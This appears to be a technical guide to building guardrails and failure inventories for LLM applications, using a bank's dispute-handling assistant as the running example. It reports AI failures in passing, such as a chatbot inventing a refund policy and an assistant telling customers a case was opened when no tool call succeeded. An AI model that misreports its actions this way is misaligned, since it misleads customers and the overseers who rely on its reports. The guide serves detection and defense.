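# Designing guardrails for LLM applications: listing possible failures and choosing automated checks or human review

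## What guardrails are and what counts as a failure

A large language model (LLM) is a program that uses patterns learned from a very large body of text to write replies to the text it receives. Companies usually offer customers an LLM application rather than the model alone. An LLM application is software that combines a model with instructions, documents, tools and an interface to do a particular job, such as answering passengers' questions about refunds. A guardrail is a safeguard that acts while the application runs. It can block or correct an input, an output or an action, or escalate it to a person.

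LLM applications can fail while appearing to work, so a team has to decide what counts as a failure before it can guard against one. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died, and the chatbot replied that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused the claim. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that Air Canada then argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and that a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in February 2024 and held the airline liable. The invented policy read like a real one, so a test of whether the chatbot was running and replying would have missed the error.

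### One request, from question to answer

A US bank's mobile app might include an assistant for disputed debit-card payments. The assistant uses the bank's documents to answer questions, and it can open a dispute case, which refers the payment to the bank's investigators. It cannot decide a claim or move money. A customer asks, "There's a $64 charge from a store I've never been to. How long do I have to dispute it?"

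That message is the input, and a guardrail can act on it before the model runs. It might remove a full card number or reject a request unrelated to payments. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes two ways to run such a check. It can finish before the model starts, which adds delay, or run alongside the model, which is faster but wastes the model's work when the message fails the check.

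Next the application fills in its prompt template, which contains the fixed instructions sent to the model with every request (such as "Answer only from the documents below") and slots for the customer's message and the documents. A simple guardrail at this step blocks the prompt if the document slot is empty.

The application fills that slot through retrieval, searching the bank's documents for passages that seem to bear on the question. A guardrail at this step can drop a passage from an expired policy, or stop the request if the search finds nothing relevant. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes a working version of the second check. The software turns the question and each retrieved passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and computes the cosine of the angle between the question's embedding and each passage's.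 A cosine of 1 means the two embeddings point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. If the average cosine falls below 0.3, the system rejects the question. It later makes a similar comparison between the answer and the passages. This should catch an answer about the wrong subject, but it will often miss a wrong number, because "within 60 days" and "within 90 days" will usually have nearly the same embedding.

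A guardrail can enforce the order of steps across several turns of a conversation. For example, it can require the customer to select a particular payment before the assistant opens a case. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists these "dialog rails" alongside rails for input, retrieval, tool execution and output, and notes that input and output rails are the most common.

Suppose the customer now says, "OK, dispute it." To open a case, the model produces a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and supplies the details, and ordinary software carries it out. Before the software does so, a guardrail can confirm that the account belongs to the person who is logged in and that the $64 payment exists. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) proposes a guardrail that lets each call pass, blocks it or returns feedback, such as a note that a required field is missing. The model can revise the call and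 retry up to a limit, after which the guardrail blocks it permanently and alerts a person.

Checks on text alone miss what an application does through its tools. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping in systems that use tools, argues that such systems also need checks on tool arguments and downstream effects. When several models pass work along a chain in OpenAI's toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first model and output guardrails only for the one that writes the final answer. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

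The last place a guardrail can act is the output, before the customer reads it. It can compare the deadline in the answer with the deadline in the policy, or withhold the answer. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out that a check at this stage may stop a bad response even after an attacker has influenced the model.

A trace is the full record of an interaction, including its inputs, documents, tool calls and outputs. Teams use it to find out what went wrong.

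### What a guardrail is not

The bank could add the line "Never state a deadline that is not in the documents" to its prompt template. This is worth doing, and the model will probably follow the instruction most of the time, but nothing stops the answer when it doesn't. A guardrail acts on the model's output whether or not the model followed its instructions. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) illustrates the difference with Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks. A separate program approves a plan only if it follows the rules and reaches the goal, so the robot executes only valid plans, however often GPT-4 generates invalid ones.

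Blocksworld is an easy case because a program can state all its rules exactly, which no program can do for a paragraph of free English about card disputes. According to the same paper, a filter blocks only the violations its own model can predict. A guardrail therefore benefits from being independent of the LLM, but it can still miss violations.

Safety training is different again, because it is part of the model itself. The companies that make models train them to refuse harmful requests, and that training applies in every application that uses the model. *AgentTrust* (2026) presents an external checker for tool calls and describes it as complementary to safety training, because it catches mistakes that the trained model still makes and doesn't require retraining the model. Safety training leaves a wider gap for the bank, because it is general and has little to do with the bank's dispute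 policy.

Off-the-shelf guardrails have a similar gap. *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that guardrails are general, address only basic safety categories and are therefore "wholly insufficient" as a legal approach to risk. This objection holds for a generic toxic-language filter but is weaker for a check that a team writes to catch a specific failure in its own application.

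An evaluator measures the quality of outputs but does not block them. Teams usually run evaluators before release or on stored traces. According to hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of courses for engineers and product managers, guardrails run directly in the request path, typically within a few milliseconds, while evaluators' results go to dashboards and regression tests. The same software can do either job. The choice depends on whether the check is fast enough to run while a customer waits, and on how the harm from blocking good answers compares with the harm from letting bad ones through.

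The guide advises teams to almost never put a slow LLM judge (a language model instructed to decide whether an output meets a criterion) in the live path. *Persona Guardrail*, however, puts a language model there, on both input and output, and gives speed as one reason for choosing its design over three alternatives. Whether a language model belongs in the live path therefore depends on how fast it is and how serious a mistake would be.

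### The kinds of check

An automated check gives a verdict without a person. It comes in three kinds, and the bank could use all of them.

- A code check is a fixed rule in ordinary software. Before the assistant tells a customer that a case is open, the rule confirms that the case system returned a case number.
- A classifier is a model trained to sort text into set categories. The bank might run one over each answer to flag personal data.
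- An LLM judge could receive the answer and the retrieved passages, with the question of whether every deadline in the answer appears in the passages.

In human review, a person judges outputs or actions before they take effect, or judges a sample of them afterwards. At the bank, a dispute specialist could approve a case before the system files it. In OpenAI's toolkit, the application records the proposed tool call without executing it and saves its state, then resumes the same run once a person has approved or rejected the call.

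These methods miss different kinds of failures. *AgentTrust* gives the example of Llama Guard, a family of small language models trained to classify text by type of hazard. Such a classifier's verdict on a command that deletes every file on a computer depends on the surrounding text, when the important fact is that nobody can undo the deletion. A code check that forbids the command would not have that problem, though it might miss the same command if someone disguised it. Every kind of check, including human review, makes errors that a team has to measure.

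Designers also have to decide what happens when a check fires. *Towards AI-Safety-by-Design* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to map the design choices, based on 32 papers. Most guardrails at the time dealt only with a model's inputs and outputs, and the taxonomy added external data, tools, plans and intermediate results. It also classified guardrails by scope (from one user's preferences to a whole industry's rules), type of data, underlying technique, whether they act automatically or need a person, and whether a rule is "hard" or allows for context. For the bank, "never open a case on someone else's account" is a hard rule.

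The taxonomy lists sixteen actions, including blocking, filtering, flagging, modifying, retrying, falling back to an alternative, and human intervention. Some, such as logging and simulation, don't stop anything by themselves and are closer to measurement than to guarding. The list is still useful because teams tend to think only of blocking. If the bank's assistant states a wrong deadline, for example, retrying with the right passage may serve the customer better than refusing to answer.

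### Failure modes, causes and effects

The common complaint that "the bot hallucinates" is too broad to use as a specification, because it covers an invented fee, a misquoted deadline and a claim about a case that does not exist, and no single check finds all of them. A person or a program can test for a narrower failure, such as "the answer states a deadline that is not in the policy document."

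That second sentence describes a failure mode, a specific, observable way the application does something it should not or fails to do something it should. The term comes from engineering. Electropedia, an online dictionary of technical terms, defines it as the "manner in which failure occurs" and gives a software example, timeout logic that times out too early. IEEE's *Failure Mode* traces the practice of listing failure modes to American military standards that required contractors to list them and follow their effects up through the system.

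A cause is the "set of circumstances" that leads to the failure, and it can originate as early as specification or design (Electropedia, *failure cause*, 2024). The engineering-software company PTC describes an effect as the failure's consequence for the operation, function or status of a product or service. In the bank's case, the mode might be a wrong deadline in the answer. The cause might be an old policy left in the document store, and the effect might be that a customer believes the deadline has passed and gives up.

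It helps to separate failure modes from their causes because one mode can have many causes. The wrong deadline might come from retrieval that returned the credit-card policy, or from a model that dropped a condition while summarizing. Each cause needs its own fix, but a single guardrail that compares deadlines with the current debit-card policy would catch the error in every case. A check against the retrieved passages alone would approve a deadline copied accurately from an old policy. hamel.dev advises reviewers to write down the problem first and leave the cause until they have decided which problems to fix. The guide also tells them to record problems that are not the model's fault, such as a missing feature.

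*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the engineering method to AI. It lists failure modes and causes, and adds the observable signals of a failure and the controls that prevent or limit it. Some of the causes are organizational. For example, an unclear escalation path can affect whether anyone notices that a model stated a wrong deadline, even though it didn't produce the error.

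### Three perspectives on one event

A team can look for failures from three perspectives. From the system perspective, the team checks whether the application works as built, including whether retrieval found the right passage and the tool call succeeded. From the use-case perspective, the team checks whether the application does its particular job correctly for a given customer. From the regulation perspective, the team checks whether the application meets its legal and policy obligations. The same event can be a failure from all three perspectives.

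*Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), quotes a customer whose bank's chat service promised to open a dispute and give a conditional credit within 48 hours. The following Tuesday there was no credit, and no dispute in online banking. The complaint leaves it unclear whether software or an employee was typing. If the bank's assistant did this, the system failure would be telling the customer that a case is open when the trace shows no successful tool call. The use-case failure would be that the customer didn't get the dispute they asked for. The bank would also have a legal problem. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, a bank must investigate promptly after a customer's oral or written notice of an error and generally reach a decision within 10 business days, according to CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for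 resolving errors*. A bank may require customers to use a particular phone number or address for notices only if it has reasonable procedures to refer them there, and falsely telling a customer that a case is open does not do that.

The perspectives can also give different results, which is the better reason for using more than one. Suppose the assistant says, "We can open a case once you have tried to resolve this with the store." Sonbuchner (2025), a Federal Reserve examiner, writes in *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* that a bank may not require this before it starts investigating. If the sentence appears in none of the bank's documents, the assistant made it up, and the answer fails from every perspective. But if it comes from an old page of the bank's FAQ, retrieval worked, the model repeated its source accurately, and every system check passes, even though the customer leaves without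 a case and the bank is in breach.

### The failure inventory

The bank keeps its findings in a failure inventory, a maintained list with one row for each failure mode. A first draft might begin like this:

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Safeguard | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer states a deadline that is not in the current debit-card policy | Old policy still in the document store | Customer gives up a valid dispute | High | LLM judge compares deadlines with the current policy | Product team |
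| Assistant says a case is open when none exists | Tool call timed out | Nobody investigates | High | Code check for a case number | Engineering |
| Assistant requires the customer to try the merchant first | Outdated FAQ page | Bank delays its investigation unlawfully | High | Compliance staff review dispute documents; LLM judge checks answers | Compliance |
| Assistant does not recognize "I never bought this" as a dispute | Instructions mention only the word "dispute" | Customer gets general information and no case | High | Classifier flags possible disputes for staff | Product team |

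The last row reflects the CFPB's warning that a chatbot may fail to recognize when a customer is invoking federal rights.

Reasonable people will disagree about what belongs in such a table. *LITMUS* (2026), which describes a method for assembling risk inventories from published evidence, notes that equally informed experts can disagree on whether a risk applies to a particular use, because the judgment involves values as well as facts. Its method links each risk to the evidence for and against it and leaves the judgment to people. The bank can do the same by attaching a trace, a complaint or a paragraph of regulation to each row, so that even when the product team and the compliance staff disagree, they are looking at the same evidence.

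## Finding failures in usage records and in the design

The bank's inventory has four rows, and the team now has to find the failures it hasn't thought of. It can read records of what the assistant did with real customers, and it can study the design and ask how each part might go wrong. Reading the records works better for finding common failures, but even a careful reading is likely to miss rare ones.

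### Reading traces

Error analysis is the systematic reading of traces to find out how an application fails. It borrows from grounded theory, a method some sixty years old in which social scientists build categories out of interviews and field notes instead of starting from a hypothesis. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, adapt the method to LLM applications. They teach the course behind hamel.dev's guide, and their procedure runs roughly as follows:

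1. Collect about 100 traces that differ from one another, covering different users and tasks. A team with no users yet can generate artificial conversations.
2. Read each trace and write a free note on whatever seems wrong from the user's point of view. This is open coding. There is no checklist and no score.
3. Sort similar notes into groups, and turn each group into a failure mode with a name and a definition. This is axial coding, which Husain and Shankar consider the most important step.
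4. Count the traces in each group.
5. Keep reading until new traces neither add a failure mode nor change an existing one. Qualitative researchers call this point theoretical saturation.

A person should read the first traces alone. Husain and Shankar's *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026) recommends annotating at least 30 traces before a coding agent (a model that can write and run software) suggests any failures, because its guesses can bias the reader. The agent can then search the remaining traces for similar cases, and the person accepts or rejects each one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends much the same procedure, ending with five to ten groups. The numbers are rules of thumb, and the second source acknowledges that none of its evidence for the procedure is a controlled result.

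When a trace contains several errors, beginners should note only the first, because an early error often causes the later ones. If a coding agent plans its work around the wrong part of a program, every later edit will be wrong too, and a reader who records each edit will count one mistake many times. The bank's assistant might mistake "I never bought this" for a general question, explain card security, and then answer a follow-up question on the wrong subject. In that case, the note should describe the misreading. This shortcut hides independent failures late in long conversations, so the team should reread some of those conversations after fixing the early errors.

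The team needs a random sample of traces to estimate how often customers encounter each failure. If it picked traces for variety, or had an agent look for likely failures, the failure counts still help it choose what to work on first.

### Six notes from the bank's assistant

Suppose a dispute specialist at the bank reads a batch of traces and writes these notes:

1. Customer asks how long she has. Answer says 60 days from the purchase. Our policy counts from the statement.
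2. "I never bought this." Assistant explains how card payments work and never offers a case.
3. Says "your case is open." The tool call timed out and there's no case number.
4. Store charged him twice. He gets a tip about pending payments. No case offered.
5. Quotes the credit-card deadline for a debit-card payment.
6. Restaurant took $84 for a $48 bill. Assistant suggests calling the restaurant. No case offered.

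Notes 1 and 5 go under "answer states a deadline that is not in the current debit-card policy." Notes 2, 4 and 6 go under "assistant does not recognize a description of a payment error as a dispute." Note 3 is the only one under "assistant says a case is open when none exists."

Note 6 fits better with notes 2 and 4 than under the existing inventory row about making customers try the merchant first, because the assistant only suggested calling the merchant and never mentioned disputes. Note 3 belongs in a separate group from notes 2, 4 and 6, even though all four customers end up without a case. A check for a case number would catch only note 3, because the assistant never claims to have opened a case in the other three conversations.

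The notes also improve the inventory. Its fourth row covered only the phrase "I never bought this," but the specialist has now seen the same failure with a double charge and a wrong amount.

### Who should read the traces

hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends that most small and medium-sized companies rely on a single domain expert, whom it calls a "benevolent dictator." Giving one person authority over the standard avoids long arguments about borderline cases. A larger organization may need several readers, and should then use Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts chance agreement, to measure how well they agree.

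The expert has to know the subject. A contractor reading note 1's trace would see "60 days," find "60 days" in the policy, and pass the answer. hamel.dev's *Should I outsource annotation & labeling to a third party?* argues more generally that experts know things about users that no written rubric fully captures. The expert doesn't need to understand the software, though. hamel.dev's *Should product managers and engineers collaborate on error analysis?* suggests asking experts "Has an appointment been made?" rather than whether the tool call succeeded. At the bank, the reading screen should show the case system's entry, or the lack of one, beside the conversation.

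The bank probably needs more than one expert. A dispute specialist who has worked from the outdated FAQ page for years may see nothing wrong with sending customers to the merchant first. Someone from compliance should read part of the sample too.

### Why the rubric comes later

Many teams begin by writing a rubric, a list of qualities such as "accurate, polite, complete," and then grade traces against it. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls it a common mistake to do this before looking at any data. In note 2's conversation, the assistant failed to notice that a customer was disputing a payment. A reader using that rubric might still give the conversation good marks, because everything the assistant said about card payments was true and courteous, and the rubric has no item for this failure.

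People's standards also change as they read outputs. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) cites earlier work by Shankar and colleagues on this "criteria drift." Lee and Kahng also interviewed five practitioners, some of them building banking chatbots, who described early releases as something like extended beta tests in which "unknown unknowns" kept turning up. A rubric written on the first day is likely to miss some of these problems.

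### What a sample misses

If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that one random trace does not contain it is 1 − p. The chance that n independent traces all lack it is (1 − p)^n. So the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A sample of 100 traces has a 63% chance of including a failure that affects 1% of conversations, but only a 9.5% chance of including one that affects 0.1%. If the bank's assistant handles 40,000 conversations a month, the rarer failure reaches about 40 customers a month. To have a 95% chance of seeing it once, the team would have to read about 3,000 traces, which would take 250 hours at five minutes each.

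Even at saturation, when a reader has found no new kind of failure for a long time, other kinds may remain, though each is uncommon. A failure that affects 3% of conversations still has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 100 random traces. These figures are optimistic because they assume the reader recognizes every failure. If the reader notices only 80% of them, the chance of finding a failure that affects 1% of conversations drops from 63% to about 55%.

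Companies that build models have the same problem on a larger scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day. Their version of the formula gives each query its own probability of drawing out the bad behavior:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

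They estimate these probabilities for a small test set, including queries that fail only once in many attempts, and extrapolate from the highest probabilities. When they used a test of 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The bank could use a simple version of this idea by asking the assistant the same deadline question 200 times instead of once.

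This extrapolation improves the estimate for a failure that somebody has already named, but it won't reveal a new kind. It also fails when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, as *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out. If none of the bank's test questions comes from a customer disputing a payment on a dead parent's account, extrapolation won't show how the assistant treats such a customer.

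Once someone has thought of a failure, however, software can often search every trace for it. For example, a simple query can list all conversations in which the assistant said a case was open but the case system has no matching entry. Because the query covers all 40,000 conversations, even a failure that occurs in 0.1% of them is easy to find. Thinking of the failure is the hard part, and studying the design can help with that.

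### Walking through the design

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured way to think of failures before they happen. Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries developed the method in the 1960s while reviewing plans for a chemical plant. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) is an international standard for it. A team takes one part of the design at a time, states what the part should do, and uses guide words such as "none" or "more" to imagine how it might do something else.

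The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) sets out the order of discussion: the intention, the deviation, its possible causes, the consequences, the existing safeguards, and any further action, with a named person responsible for it. If the safeguards are sufficient, the team moves on. The guidelines recommend five to eight people, including both designers and operators, and an experienced chair who is independent of the operator. Under the guidelines, the group also identifies problems in the meeting and leaves the solutions for later.

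The bank might invite an engineer, the dispute specialist, a compliance officer, the product manager and someone who runs the case system, with a chair from another department. Five guide words applied to four parts of the assistant give twenty prompts:

| Part | None | More | Less | Wrong | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Finds nothing, and the model answers from memory | Returns debit-card and credit-card policies together | Returns the deadline without its exceptions | Returns an expired policy | New policy enters the search index a week after it takes effect |
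| Answer | Customer sees a blank reply | Adds a promise of a refund | Leaves out how to reach a person | States the wrong deadline | Appears after the customer has closed the app |
| Opening a case | Assistant claims a case without calling the tool | Opens two cases for one payment | Includes one of three disputed payments | Disputes the wrong payment | Case reaches the system the next day |
| Handover to staff | Nobody watches the queue on Sunday | Staff receive so many alerts that they skim | Staff don't receive the earlier messages | Goes to the credit-card team | Staff see it after the legal deadline |

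In the example of the late case, the system is meant to record a dispute when the customer reports it. Someone from the case-system team mentions that the system goes down for maintenance on some nights and that tool calls wait in a queue until morning. The case then carries the next day's date, so the bank counts its 10 business days from the wrong day. No safeguard exists, so the engineer agrees to have the time of the customer's message sent with the case. The dispute specialist could have read traces for weeks without finding this problem, because only a few conversations fall in the maintenance window and they look normal.

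HAZOP is harder to apply to a language model than to a pipe, because a pipe has one intended flow and an answer in free English has dozens of intended properties. The team could spend a month filling in a table like this one, so it should start with the parts that affect customers' money or rights. According to the New South Wales guidelines, guide words are meant to lead a team to "every conceivable way" that an operation could deviate from its design, but that is unrealistic when one component can write almost anything.

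*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adapts the method to systems with trained components. It studies each function as a unit, includes the data flows between functions, and adds words about timing, such as "early." But according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), studies outside traditional safety-critical fields such as self-driving cars had mostly discussed how teams might use hazard analysis rather than the results of using it. The same paper argues that the analysis leads developers to safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring, human oversight and a different user interface. The maintenance-night example fits this, since no change to the model or its prompt would fix the date.

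Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, recommend HAZOP and similar methods when a team can't list all the possible events or assign probabilities to them. They contrast HAZOP with failure mode and effects analysis, which begins with a list of failure modes and so suits a team that already has one.

Published lists can supply ideas when a team runs out of its own. Gutfraind and Bier describe a project that checked an existing retrieval application against a catalog of more than 100 ways to reduce risk. The reviewers judged 15% of the entries highly promising and new to the project, and they had already considered or used another 31%. The catalog lists safeguards rather than failures, but a team working from a general list of failures should probably also expect to discard most of it and still find the exercise useful. Lists of difficult inputs help too. Lee and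 Kahng's interviewees tested for nonsensical or off-topic questions, since customers "try anything," and for things a particular client prohibits, such as mentioning a competitor's products.

### Why findings often lead to no change

A list of failures is only useful if somebody acts on it. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, at companies ranging from tiny startups to the Fortune 500. Seventeen of them struggled to turn evaluation results into improvements.

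Some results were too vague to act on. One team tested a chatbot with a user who found it patronizing. The team believed her but could not tell from her comment whether to change the tone of the prompt, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation. Other results were precise but did not show the cause. One interviewee said the problem turned out to be "the combination of these six things", and finding that out required a separate set of tests. Another asked colleagues, "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?" Their best answer was to monitor for trends, and nobody would say whether they would withdraw the product over a bad score.

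That team had settled on groundedness as its measure partly because it was the option its members rejected least. This tends to happen when a team chooses a score before it knows its failures. The score of 0.5 is less useful to an engineer than a report identifying two traces that state a deadline not in the current policy. The engineer can open both traces, look at the retrieved passages, and see within minutes whether the search or the model went wrong.

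van der Maden and colleagues suggest that during design a team should ask three things about each component: what its most likely failure is, how the team would detect it, and what the team could adjust. The answers amount to most of a row in a failure inventory. One interviewee's team went further and used system theoretic process analysis, a relative of HAZOP that starts from outcomes the team wants to prevent and turns them into requirements. Each test then corresponds to a requirement, so a failed test shows the team which requirement the product has broken.

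The researchers also advise changing one thing at a time and recording the effect. This is sensible, but it won't find a fault that appears only when two settings combine, which was the problem facing the interviewee with six suspected causes. All of this advice comes from related work and from what successful teams reported in the interviews, and the researchers did not test it. They held the interviews in early 2025. They recruited participants partly through professional networks, so people who already cared about evaluation may be overrepresented. If so, the problem could be worse elsewhere.

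One interviewee described a part of the problem that is unrelated to method: when findings arrived late, colleagues launched the product and promised to deal with the problems afterwards. Naming an owner in each row of the inventory makes doing this a little more embarrassing, but doesn't prevent it unless the owner can delay a release.

### When a model drafts the categories

Reading traces is slow, and several tools use a language model for some or all of it. *CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source example from IBM. A judge model critiques and scores each answer. The software then shortens the critiques of imperfect answers, groups them into recurring issues, and matches each critique to those issues to count how often each issue occurs. The user can let the judge look for any issue, give it some issues to look for alongside others it may find, or restrict it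 to a fixed list.

On question-answering tasks with supplied documents, judges given specific issues to look for found more unsupported claims, including some that judges in the general setting missed. Judges in the general setting found problems nobody had listed, such as answers that broke off abruptly, so a team could reasonably run both.

CLEAR's categories are often too broad for building guardrails. On a set of technical-support questions, the most common issue it found with one model was "Omission of necessary details or steps," in 36% of answers. That gives the developer little more to act on than the groundedness score did. Twelve practitioners and researchers who tried the tool rated it 4.25 out of 5 for saving time but only 3.83 for trustworthiness, and some found the issues vague. The judge also had no reference answers in these tests. If the bank used it the same way, it could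 pass an answer with a deadline copied from an old policy.

Newer tools follow the social-science method more closely. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assigns open coding, axial coding and maintaining the list to separate model-driven agents. Each code comes with a supporting quotation from the trace. The system stops when the number of new categories stays below a threshold for two consecutive rounds, which is stricter than relying on a person's sense that nothing new is coming up.

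On three benchmarks where experts had already classified the failures, the system recovered 73% to 91% of the experts' failure modes. It also found some they had missed, including one in which an agent announces a change of plan and never carries it out, much like the bank's assistant claiming to have opened a case when it hadn't. These are good results, but the system still missed about a quarter of the experts' categories on two of the three benchmarks, and the figures don't measure how severe the missed ones were. Another language model determined which categories matched, and some of the extra categories may be noise rather than failures the experts overlooked.

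*Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader* (Bakshi, 2025) describes a lesson where ChatGPT drafted categories from a set of notes and left out "Did not invoke tool." A similar omission at the bank could leave note 3, the only note in its group, without a category. The course therefore has people apply the drafted categories to the notes by hand, which quickly reveals any note that doesn't fit. hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) lets a model propose groupings and suggest categories for new traces, but has people do the first reading and approve the final list. In Husain's newer tool, a person annotates while an agent updates the list and rechecks earlier traces for each new pattern.

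Models have improved a great deal since the 2025 warnings, and Lu and colleagues' results suggest that a team with thousands of traces should have a model read them all. The bank's specialist should still read the first 30, mainly because the model lacks the specialist's knowledge of the bank.

### Starting from data or from known risks

The best recent evidence for starting with a system's traces rather than a list of risks comes from *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026). It presents AdaMAST, software that builds a list of failure modes for each system from that system's traces. Lists for six different fields overlapped by only 14% on average, measured as the number of failure modes two lists share divided by the number of distinct ones across the two. If one general list were enough, these lists should have been much more alike. A public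 list also won't include a failure as specific as counting the 60 days from the purchase instead of the statement.

But in one of the same paper's tests, most of the gain came from having a list at all, not from tailoring it. The researchers compared AdaMAST with MAST, their own earlier list of 14 general failure modes, by giving each to a coding agent as a guide for checking its work on a small set of programming problems. The agent solved 60% with free-form reflection and no list, 68% with the general list and 70% with the tailored one. The tailored list did better on another test, where it beat the general one by 3.4 to 4.5 percentage points when choosing the best of several attempts. Tailoring is therefore worth the extra work, though the benefit is smaller than one might expect from the 14% figure.

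The bank has two further reasons to begin with known risks. Regulation E applied before the assistant had its first customer, so if the bank waits for a trace that shows a breach, it will already have broken the law. The sample will also probably not include a rare failure with severe consequences. Reading traces first is therefore incomplete advice for a product that handles people's money, although it is right for one whose worst failure is an annoying answer.

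The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because Husain warns against grading traces with a rubric written in advance, and a team can study its design before launch without doing that. The bank can hold its HAZOP, enter the results in the inventory, and then have the specialist read the first 30 traces without consulting the inventory. The specialist will remember the HAZOP meeting, but writing free notes is still very different from checking traces against a list. Afterwards the team merges the failures from the specialist's notes with those in the inventory. It searches all its traces for each failure that came only from the design, and keeps the severe ones even if the search finds nothing. If the traces contain a failure that the HAZOP missed, the team applies the guide words to that component again.

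## Answers that depart from their source documents

Two of the dispute specialist's six notes record a deadline that doesn't match the bank's debit-card policy. The bank supplies its documents to the model to prevent such errors, but a model can depart from a document it has just received. Context adherence is the degree to which the supplied documents support the claims in the model's answer. Many papers call it groundedness or faithfulness, and call an unsupported claim a hallucination.

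### Context adherence and truth

An answer can adhere to its source documents and still be wrong, as when the assistant accurately repeats a deadline from an expired policy. A correct answer can also lack support in the documents. For example, the assistant might tell a customer that she doesn't have to contact the store before the bank investigates. This is correct under Regulation E, but a context-adherence check will flag it if no retrieved passage includes this rule.

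*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which conflict with the supplied text, from extrinsic ones, which a reader can't verify from it. The bank should treat the two differently, because a claim that conflicts with the current policy is almost certainly wrong, while one that the policy doesn't mention may be true. If the same unmentioned claim keeps turning up, the best fix may be to add a document.

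### Six ways to lose support

A check that compares an answer with the retrieved passages finds some failures easily and misses others altogether.

| Failure mode | Example at the bank | Does the check find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval misses the right document | Search returns only the credit-card policy, and the answer repeats its deadline | No, because the passage supports the claim |
| Model ignores a retrieved document | The current policy is in the prompt, but the answer gives a deadline of 120 days | Usually |
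| Answer adds a claim | "We'll text you when the case closes" | Usually |
| Answer drops a qualifier | The policy allows 10 business days, or 45 days if the bank credits the account in the meantime; the answer promises 10 | Sometimes |
| Answer blends two sources | "Report it within 60 days, and you don't have to pay the $64 while we investigate" | Often not |
| Answer covers a question that the documents don't | Customer asks whether a dispute affects her credit score, and the assistant replies "No" | Usually |

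Answers that blend two source documents are the hardest to catch. For example, a credit-card customer can often withhold a disputed amount, but a debit-card customer has already paid. If the first half of a sentence matches the debit-card policy and the second half matches the credit-card policy, a check that evaluates each half separately will approve both. This failure is easier to prevent than to detect. If the bank labels each document with the product it covers, ordinary software can discard the credit-card passages before a debit-card question goes to the model.

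A dropped qualifier is hard to catch because the remaining claim is incomplete rather than invented. The words "10 business days" do appear in the policy, so the check has to test whether the answer omits a condition that the passage attaches to them. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) proposes measuring coverage as well as support, by comparing each answer with a complete set of the relevant facts. The bank can't list every relevant fact for every question, but the dispute specialist could do so for common questions. For example, an answer about the deadline has to include its length, the date it runs from and how to report the error.

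### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose a customer asks how long she has to dispute the $64 charge, and the assistant replies:

> You can report this payment in the app or by phone, and you don't need to contact the store first. You have 90 days from the purchase to report it. We usually finish our investigation within 10 business days, and we'll send you the result within three business days after that.

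The check begins by splitting the answer into separate claims. Each claim has to make sense by itself, so "report it" becomes "report an error on a debit-card payment." Splitting too finely separates a condition from the statement it limits. Different models also split the same answer differently. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* reports that when a model from another family extracted the claims, the ranking of the systems under test stayed the same, but the scores for individual answers correlated at only 0.82. Someone choosing between two models can ignore that difference in scores, but it matters more for a guardrail, which has to judge one answer at a time.

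Next, the software finds the passages relevant to each claim, typically by comparing embeddings. When the policy is only a few pages long, supplying the whole document instead is safer, because a search that missed the right passage once may miss it again.

Then a classifier or an LLM judge decides whether the passages support each claim. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) includes a prompt for this step, in which the judge marks each claim yes or no and copies the exact sentence that supports it. Code can then check whether that sentence occurs in the document, but not whether it supports the claim.

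For the customer's answer, the verdicts look like this:

| Claim | Debit-card policy | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer can report the error in the app or by phone | Lists both | Yes |
| The customer need not contact the store first | Same | Yes |
| The customer has 90 days from the purchase | 60 days from the date the bank sends the statement | No |
| The bank usually finishes within 10 business days | Same | Yes |
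| The bank sends the result within three business days after finishing | Same | Yes |

The last step combines the verdicts, usually into a proportion:

context adherence = supported claims ÷ all claims = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

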